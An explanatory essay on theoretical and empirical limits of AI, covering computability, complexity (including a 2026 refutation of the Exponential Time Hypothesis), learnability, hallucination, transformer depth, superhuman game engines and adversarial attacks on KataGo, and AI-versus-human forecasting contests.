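AIXI is uncomputable because of the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Then someone could write a program D that takes any program $p$, uses H to find out whether $p$ stops when given its own code, and then loops forever if $p$ would stop and stops if $p$ would loop forever. Given its own code, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

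Some people have inferred that an AI system could not analyse its own code well enough to improve it. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, an undated forum post, argues that the proof rules out only a method that is right about every program. A method that may return "don't know" can handle more and more cases, and a system that cannot analyse one design can try another. Mathematicians have made similar progress on the halting problem itself. In 2024 a group of volunteers determined which of the roughly 17 trillion possible five-state Turing machines stop when started on a blank tape. The slowest to stop takes 47,176,870 steps. But in 2023 Johannes Riebel described a larger machine, with 745 states, that never stops if the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, although nobody can prove from those axioms that it never stops.

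Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 concern formal systems, in which a fixed set of axioms and rules determines what counts as a proof. If such a system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, some true statements have no proof in it, including the statement that the system is consistent.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes minds superior to machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. They reasoned that a machine that proves theorems is equivalent to some formal system, and that Gödel's method produces a statement that this system can't prove but a human mathematician can see is true. They concluded that the mathematician is not equivalent to any machine.

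The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam made before Lucas published, is that the mathematician can't see that the statement is true either. Gödel proved that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent. Nobody knows that about a system complicated enough to match a human mind, and people hold contradictory beliefs often enough to make it doubtful. Penrose accepted that his conclusion required brains to do something no computer can, and proposed that unknown physics in the brain allows it. If he is wrong and brains are computable, the limits that Turing and Gödel proved apply equally to people.

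Gödel's theorems also allow machines to do a great deal of mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, which he said "far outpaced" him near the end. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the 17-million-line proof about a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The whole proof is in Lean, so a formal system was enough to prove a statement that had gone unproved for more than 160 years.

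### Problems that take too long

A problem that a computer could solve in principle may still take longer than the age of the universe. The best-known examples are the NP-complete problems. A computer can check a proposed solution to one of them quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find a solution in every case. A fast method for any one of these problems would yield fast methods for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is known as P ≠ NP.

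One NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. Take $n$ on/off switches and a list of rules, each about no more than three of them. One rule might require at least one of the following: switch 4 off, switch 7 on, switch 9 on. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Brute force tries all $2^n$ settings. A computer that checks a trillion settings a second gets through about $3 \times 10^{19}$ in a year, which is enough for about 65 switches. Since

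$$\log_2 10^6 \approx 19.9,$$

a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more. If everything worth doing required this kind of search, even an enormous growth in computing power would make AI only slightly more capable.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen responds to this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Proofs of hardness generally concern worst cases and exact answers, but a system can be useful if it finds good answers to the cases that come up in practice. A system might also replace a hard problem with an easier one that serves the same purpose. People face the same hard problems, so an AI system can do better than they do without solving the problems perfectly.

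Some problems that are hard in the worst case can still be solved, or nearly solved, at large scale. In the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, the standard exact method takes roughly $2^n$ steps for $n$ cities. Yet researchers have found a route through 1.9 million of the world's towns and cities that is provably within 0.05% of the shortest. Chip designers' programs routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables, because the rules in real designs have a structure that the programs can exploit.

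For some problems, even approximation has a limit. If every rule in a 3-SAT problem involves three different switches, a random setting satisfies seven-eighths of the rules on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee beating that share by any fixed margin, even when some setting satisfies all the rules. Encryption is another exception, because its designers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case. A superintelligence might never guess a well-chosen 256-bit key, although it could still steal the key.

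These limits don't rule out human-level intelligence, since people manage without fast solutions to NP-complete problems. They also don't show how far beyond human performance, short of perfection, a machine could get.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP allows for many speeds between fast and exponential, so researchers have often relied on a stronger assumption. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that for some constant $c > 0$, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. Hundreds of results about the limits of algorithms depend on it. In late October 2026, within about a day of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic announced AI-assisted proofs that ETH is false. These are the "candidate refutations" that Genewein and colleagues mention.

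Both companies presented an algorithm that counts the settings obeying all the rules in a time of

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The $O$ hides a constant factor in the exponent. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so the exponent per switch eventually falls below any fixed $c$, which refutes the hypothesis.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with three switches and two rules: switch 1 or 2 must be on, and switch 2 or 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, counting for each rule separately and multiplying doesn't work. The method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, $(1-T)$ times switch 2 plus $T$ times switch 3, and the count becomes $5 - 2T$. At $T = 1$ the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the problem splits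 into two parts, with three good settings and one, and the count is $3 \times 1 = 3$. Working back from that value to $T = 0$ with the slope of $-2$ gives the correct answer, 5. OpenAI's algorithm does this for large, interconnected problems, where most of the difficulty lies in finding blends that split the problem without much computation.

By 7 November the proofs had passed several checks, but Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, who are organising a public review, had not given a verdict. Volunteers had rerun both companies' Lean proofs with independent checking programs, and outside researchers had filled a gap between the companies' models of a computer and the standard one, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). The organisers still had to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis as researchers understand it, and to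 check OpenAI's fastest version, which the company had not fully formalised.

Many specialists are already treating the hypothesis as refuted, before the review is complete. Lance Fortnow had not checked the proof himself when he wrote Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, told AFP he felt vindicated. The refutation is very probably correct, though the review could still find a problem with the definitions.

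The new algorithms are of no practical use. If the hidden constant in OpenAI's general bound were 3, the bound would beat brute force only above about $10^{126}$ switches, while the observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Dias and Lima also traced the actual constants for problems with a limited number of rules per switch, and found that OpenAI's proof guarantees no advantage there until the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint drafted with Claude, Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's algorithm. Even in a favourable case, he found that its proven bound starts to beat the best existing methods only at about $2^{420}$ rules, or about $10^{126}$.

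Most of the theory needs only small repairs. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms are too slow to violate it. The paper shows that many limits derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis survive with a very slightly smaller exponent. Fortnow points out that the algorithms give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same seems to be true of several network problems whose solutions must be connected, according to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026).

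The episode weakens the case for treating such hypotheses as limits. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) lists two other standard conjectures that were also refuted within weeks in October. One was that finding three numbers in a list of $n$ that add up to zero takes essentially $n^2$ steps. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams found a method that takes about $n^{1.9992}$ steps, which for a billion numbers saves less than 2% if constants are ignored. The evidence for these conjectures was largely that many capable people had failed to find faster algorithms. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) uses the same two cases to argue that experience of designing algorithms is a limited basis for believing a problem is hard. P ≠ NP has survived far more attempts to refute it, but it is also unproven.

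### Can a machine learn human-like behaviour from data?

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claim a more direct limit on present methods in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer who has unlimited access to examples of how people behave in various situations and can use any learning method she likes. She must find a program, within a given length limit, that behaves as a person might, even if only slightly more often than chance. They assume such a program exists.

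Their proof is a reduction, which shows that solving one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. Earlier work had shown that it is NP-hard to distinguish data that some short program fits perfectly from data that no short program fits better than chance. A fast method for the engineer's task would solve this problem, and so would give fast randomised methods for every problem in NP. They conclude that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, since almost nobody believes such methods exist. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis don't affect this conclusion, because the new algorithms are still far too slow.

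Michael Guerzhoy replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The reduction works only if the engineer's method succeeds on any data that a short program could produce, including data built to encode a hard puzzle. But human behaviour is a particular, highly structured kind of data. Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired without defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the biases of actual learning systems, which find some patterns much more easily than others.

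His objection is strong. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same reasoning would show that a machine can't learn to recognise handwritten digits, which neural networks have done well since the 1990s. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method can learn everything that is learnable in principle.

The theorem assumes that a program for human behaviour exists, so it does not rule out human intelligence. Children acquire much of their behaviour from limited experience, so such learning must be feasible for something with the right starting point. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution took billions of years to supply that starting point, and did not do it by imitating samples of human behaviour. Even so, their theorem would not cover a system that learns by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, or one that is highly capable without being human-like.

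### Hallucination

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli offer a proof that no language model can avoid it entirely. They count any answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination. Their argument resembles Turing's. They list all possible models as $h_1, h_2, h_3, \dots$ and all possible questions as $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$. They then define the correct answers so that the answer to $s_1$ differs from $h_1$'s, the answer to $s_2$ differs from both $h_1$'s and $h_2$'s, and so on. Model $h_k$ is therefore wrong about $s_k$ and every later question.

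The proof is valid, but it depends on answers chosen to make the models fail. If human brains are computable, the same construction applies to people too. The proof also puts no lower bound on how often a model errs on questions people ask. Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues proved in 2025 that a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still have a negligible chance of error on the next one.

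*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and three co-authors, examines errors that models make in practice. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer them from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text, and whose probabilities are accurate overall, should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

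This bound applies to models that always answer. A model that can say "I don't know" can avoid hallucination altogether, at the price of answering fewer questions. Kalai and colleagues blame its persistence partly on tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for either a mistake or an admission of ignorance, so that guessing always pays. They suggest deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, where $t$ is a stated level of confidence. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then expects to score

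$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a mistake costs three points. The bound applies to people as well: someone who had to guess the birthday of everyone they had ever read about would do badly, whatever their intelligence.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers, often around a hundred, to produce each token. Most of the work within a layer happens in parallel, so a longer input adds parallel work but no more sequential steps.

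William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that anything a transformer computes in one pass, with realistic numerical precision, can also be computed by a class of very shallow circuits known as TC⁰. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that such circuits can't do certain simple sequential tasks, such as following five cups through a long series of shuffles and reporting where each ends up.

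The limit may not matter much for the cups. A transformer could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for a thousand shuffles and 20 for a million. A model with a hundred layers might be deep enough for any sequence it is likely to be given. Other tasks seem to have no such shortcut, such as simulating an arbitrary computer program, where each step can depend on the one before.

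Step-by-step reasoning removes the limit, because each token the model writes becomes input to another pass. In the cups example, the model can write down the cups' positions after every shuffle, and each update is easy. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of written steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square. P is the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues got a similar result the same year and tested it on small transformers. Writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy on sequential tasks, including the composition of shuffles, especially for models with few layers.

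These proofs show that suitable settings of a transformer's weights exist, but not that training will find them. Long computations also still take a lot of compute, since a transformer may need to write out about a million steps to do a task with a million sequential steps.

The brain has a similar limit. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that people recognise a face or a word in about half a second, which gives the brain's slow neurons time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. Few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers in half a second, but most can do it with pencil and paper given more time.

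## Games in which machines have passed people

Proofs about the limits of computation apply to both people and machines, but they rarely show how far below those limits people are. Games come closer to showing this because they have clear results, machines have played some of them better than anyone alive for years, and we know what perfect play achieves in a few of them.

### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised around 1960. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts their results. If A has the rating $R_A$ and B has the rating $R_B$, then A's expected score per game is

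$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives $1/(1 + 0.1)$, or about 91%. A lead of 800 gives $1/(1 + 0.01)$, or about 99%. Players who do better than the formula predicts gain points, and those who do worse lose them.

Magnus Carlsen topped the December 2026 rating list of FIDE, the International Chess Federation, with 2,804 points, according to Report's *FIDE reytinqi* (2026). The best chess programs have ratings somewhat above 3,600 on lists that enthusiasts maintain. These programs earn their ratings almost entirely by playing each other, so the two scales may not be comparable. Taken at face value, the 800-point gap means that Carlsen could expect about one draw and no wins in 50 games against one of these programs.

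Engines have gained Elo points at a fairly steady rate, and some writers contrast this "linear" progress with exponential progress elsewhere in AI. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, $s$, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other:

$$\frac{s_A}{s_B} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}.$$

Every 120-point gain in Elo rating doubles an engine's odds against a fixed opponent. An engine that gains 120 points a year is therefore improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one. A claim that chess shows diminishing returns means little without a stated scale.

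### How much headroom each game has

A careful adult can always draw at noughts and crosses, even against a perfect player. The game has only 5,478 possible positions.

Draughts, on the usual 64-square board, has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible positions. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked backwards from finished games to find the correct result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the start until the lines of play needed for the proof reached those positions. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, had very little room to improve. He lost only a handful of games in some forty years, and in 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program by four wins to two, with 33 draws.

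Chess is far too large to solve completely, although computers have worked out every ending with up to seven pieces. One of those endings takes 549 moves to win, far more than a person could plan. Most experts believe that the full game is a draw with best play, but nobody has proved it. Top engines draw nearly all their games from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers usually start games from openings that favour one side.

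All these draws make ratings a poor guide to how much engines can still improve, because two players who nearly always draw will have similar ratings even if one is much better. This weakens the novelist Hugh Howey's argument in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?* that engines improved more slowly as they approached a limit somewhere above 3,500, and that intelligence in general may have a similar limit at some multiple of the human level. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, shows how large the effect of draws can be. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses those estimates to explore the likely continuations. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero beat the engine Stockfish 155 times, lost 6 times and drew 839. Its score of 57.45%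 corresponds to a lead of only 52 rating points.

By the same arithmetic, a perfect player that won 10% of its games against today's best engine and drew the rest would be rated only 35 points higher. Engine ratings could therefore level off because chess allows draws, whether or not there is much left to learn about the game.

Go players measure large differences in skill by the number of extra stones the weaker player places at the start. Before programs became strong, leading professionals guessed that they would need three or four stones to play evenly against a perfect player. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then among the best players in the world, and won. A professional with nine stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022).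 The gap between the best people and perfect play is probably more than two stones and certainly less than nine. No one knows how much of that gap programs have closed.

### What more computing power buys

The clearest measurements come from Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board and draws are impossible. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-style players with different amounts of computing power on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. On each board, strength barely changed at first, then rose by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in computing power, and levelled off when play became perfect. Larger boards needed more computing power to reach perfect play.

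On the rising part, a player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the time, a gain of about 120 Elo points per doubling. In Elo, this looks like steeply diminishing returns, because each further 120 points requires doubling the computing power again. On the scale that Ord describes, strength doubles when computing power does, so the returns don't diminish until play is nearly perfect.

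Search can also make a trained network much stronger. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor at Go, at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Games between closely related programs probably exaggerate such gaps, but this one is still very large. In chess, a common rule of thumb was that doubling an engine's speed added 50 to 70 rating points. The best engines now gain much less than that in long games, but so many of those games are drawn that it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown comes from approaching perfect play.

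### Games at odds

A handicap is one way to deal with the problem of draws. In chess, the stronger side can give "odds" by starting without one of its pieces. Human opponents make mistakes that a stronger player can exploit, so odds games against them measure how much missing material superior skill can make up for.

Even a very strong chess engine can play badly when it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. In 2020 the engine Komodo played six games without a knight against the grandmaster David Smerdon, who lost the first and won the other five. An ordinary engine assumes perfect replies, so when it is far behind, every move looks losing and it has little reason to prefer one that sets its opponent a difficult problem. *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes how the volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a free engine modelled on AlphaZero, trained a network specially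 for games with such a handicap. They also changed the search to allow for a weaker opponent. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in these games, finding the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that Leela often has to give up a few more pawns to do so.

The most careful test took place in Jerusalem in November 2025. Strong club players and masters, rated 1900 to 2463, played Leela at the slow "classical" speed, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Of the 31 games Leela started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). It did this while moving at blitz speed and playing up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

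A performance rating is the rating at which a player would be expected to get a given set of results. Leela scored 71% against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 155 points, which gives a performance rating of 2321. The table compares this rating with two sets of blitz games.

| Leela starts without | Time for each player | Opponents | Leela's performance rating |
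|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 31 games, average rating 2166 | 2321 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 59 games against top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | 2909 |
| A queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | Over 400 games, mainly against masters and grandmasters | 2582 (FIDE blitz) |

The last row comes from a public challenge in March 2026. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds programs, offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters failed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded, winning by 20 points to 14 after losing more games than he won on his first day (Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026)). *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that the queen-for-knight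 program, when new, performed at about 2250 in rapid games on Lichess, a chess website. In the 2026 challenge it performed at about 2860 in blitz. Some of the difference comes from the faster games, which suit the engine.

Results from casual online play deserve less trust than those from Jerusalem, where there was prize money for wins and draws and the organisers ruled out cheating. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* argues that the online results are biased in Leela's favour, and a spike in one of its graphs comes from a single user who played more than a thousand games.

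The size of the handicap Leela can overcome depends heavily on how long its opponent has to think. In a 60-move game, the slow time limit in the table gives each player about 24 times as long as the faster rook-odds limit. Players usually perform about 500 points better with that much more time, and the Leela Chess Zero project found a difference of about 600 at rook odds. The usual figure is about 110 points for each doubling of a person's thinking time, close to what Jones found for computing power in Hex. Everyone who won at rook odds in Jerusalem had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

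At the slow speed, the project estimates that Leela would be evenly matched with an opponent rated about 2400 if it starts without a rook, and about 2600 if it starts without a knight. So skill can make up for a missing rook against a good master, but not against a strong grandmaster with time to think. This partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that intellectual advantages can outweigh a large disadvantage in resources. It also shows how quickly the advantage shrinks when the other side has time and makes few mistakes. The odds games also weaken Howey's argument, because engines became far better at beating people from bad positions during years when their ordinary ratings had supposedly levelled off.

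### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. When it examines about 4,000 positions before each move, it is much stronger than the best human players. But Wang and colleagues trained a program that beat it at this setting in 97% of games.

Their attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could find out how KataGo's network would respond to any position but could not see the numbers inside it. The researchers trained the attacker only on its own moves, so it learned to exploit this particular opponent and never became good at Go. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

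The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Extra search helped KataGo only a little. Even when it examined ten million positions per move, which would take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

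Amateurs can beat the attacker easily. Elo ratings cannot represent this, because they only work if anyone who beats the winner would also beat the loser. A score of 97% would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo, and the amateurs higher still. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

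KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of its games against the updated program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested whether any simple fix would last.

The researchers first tested newer versions of KataGo, which had practised ring positions much longer. A retrained attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness in a slightly older version. This attacker could get KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where the rule against repetition stopped KataGo from taking a stone back.

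Next, the researchers trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers when it searched enough. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81% of games at a moderate level of search. Finally, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, which was also vulnerable to the ring trick. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays an equal opponent with the same blind spots is unlikely to explore such positions.

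Programs for some smaller games have no such weakness. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy for a two-player form of poker so nearly unbeatable that a person could not show a reliable profit against it in a lifetime of play. No one can do the same calculation for Go, which has more than $10^{170}$ possible positions.

The attacks show that a system's average performance can rise far above the human level while it still makes mistakes that a novice could easily learn to avoid. People who can practise against a copy of a superhuman system may find ways to beat it that its record against ordinary opponents doesn't reveal. But the attacks depended on an opponent that never learned from its defeats, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training against such attacks might eventually make them impractical to find. The attacks also don't show that Go programs are close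 to the limit of how well they can play.

### Teaching grandmasters with AlphaZero

A machine might beat people only because it calculates faster, or it might also use ideas that people don't know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to people.

The researchers treated a concept as a pattern of activity inside AlphaZero's network. They looked for patterns that were consistently stronger in the line of play AlphaZero chose than in lines it had examined and rejected. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system play similar positions better and if it contained information missing from human games. In one example, AlphaZero withdrew its queen and moved its pieces to the other side of the board, although most players would capture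 a pawn beside the enemy king and continue the attack. AlphaZero's slow plan was the only way to keep its advantage.

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the Lichess article *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. They tried to solve a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. The preprint *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023) reports that the share of correct answers rose for all four, from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

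The study included only four grandmasters and had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores don't show that the grandmasters would win more games. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. Still, it suggests that some of AlphaZero's advantage comes from knowledge that people can learn, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a trained network can only recombine human concepts. AlphaZero trained without human games, so the study is weaker evidence about language models, which learn mostly from human writing.

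Learning from machines has not let people catch up with them. For some years, a person working with a chess engine could beat an engine alone, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to such teams. Today a person adds little or nothing to a top engine in a game at normal speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people who use AI to keep pace with AI, but in chess this was true only for a while.

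### What does not carry over

AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in about nine hours. This was possible because the rules never change and a computer can work out exactly what position follows from any move. Practice required only electricity and computer time, and every game ended with an undisputed result. By contrast, a system that designs drugs has to wait for cells to grow, and a mistake in a real negotiation may be impossible to undo. Even some games, such as pinball, can't be simulated exactly, because tiny differences in the ball's path soon grow large. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to check whether an idea is useful in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

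Opponents outside games also have more options than a chess player does, such as refusing to play, calling in allies or unplugging the other side's computer. Leela can keep a position complicated for 70 moves because its opponent has to stay at the board and answer every threat.

Board games also remove some of the advantages that AI would have elsewhere. Players take turns making one move, so a million copies of an engine playing the same side would still get only one move per turn. Outside games, the copies could work on a million problems at once. How much they would achieve depends on the returns to intelligence, which board games don't measure.

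## Trials of AI against people in persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far surpass people at chess, but they think few real-world tasks leave so much room to improve on human performance. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they gave two testable examples. They predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the human forecasters work in teams and have simple automated tools.

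Their reason is that both tasks have a high irreducible error, which comes from chance in the events themselves and which no skill can remove. They think trained people already perform close to that limit. If so, even a vastly more intelligent machine would have little advantage at either task, though both matter a great deal in politics. The essay doesn't say how large a lead would count as meaningful.

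### The error no forecaster can remove

A common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability $f$, the score is $(f-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

If the event's true chance is $q$, the forecaster's expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-o)^2\right] = q(1-q) + (f-q)^2.$$

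The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's mistake. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecaster still expects a score of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. Someone who says 60% expects 0.22, so an error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score.

Such a small difference is hard to detect because luck affects each score much more than skill does. With questions like this one, it would take about 340 for the expected gap between the two forecasters to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for a reliable result. Most contests between people and AI have had far fewer questions.

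The irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose each event in a group looks 70% likely, which gives a forecaster who says 70% an expected score of 0.21. A better-informed forecaster can tell that half of the events have a 90% chance and the other half 50%. Her expected score is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17. The difference of 0.04 looked like chance but came from missing information. Chaos may make some of the remaining uncertainty impossible to remove, but forecasters who all read the same news can't tell how much from their own scores.

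### Professional forecasters against bots

The closest test of the prediction comes from Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems give probabilities for future events. It pays a team of ten "Pros", forecasters with strong records, to compete against a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026 the two teams answered the same 99 questions, on subjects such as politics, business, technology and health. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts, and Metaculus chose the bot team based on results from other questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

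Metaculus compares the teams with a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team gets

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. An average of zero means the teams did equally well. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 41% instead of 50%.

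| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no steady improvement until mid-2025, then nearly caught up with the Pros within a year. The 95% confidence interval for spring 2026 runs from −4.87 to 2.37, which rules out a large lead for the bots. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

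Individual results moved in the same direction. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that only four did so in the summer, when Pros took six of the top ten places. Adding more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten.

The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. The results are consistent with a limit that people have nearly reached, and equally consistent with AI that is overtaking people and happens to be level with them in 2026. If the limit is real, the bots should stay near zero as the models behind them improve. The change between spring and summer was too small to show which explanation is right (p = 0.784), but a few more seasons would give a much better idea.

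### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

Superforecasters are the people who did best in large forecasting tournaments, including a US government-funded series in the early 2010s. ForecastBench, a continually updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with them directly. In July 2026 the institute published its conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

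On the leaderboard that month, the superforecasters' median forecast still came first, with an index score of 69.3. Several AI systems, including Google's Gemini, fell within its margin of error, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. Lightning Rod sells AI forecasting, but it also pointed out a weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, when they answered a different set of 200 questions, so ForecastBench has to adjust for how hard each set was. A statistical tie based on adjusted scores is weaker evidence than a tie on the same questions.

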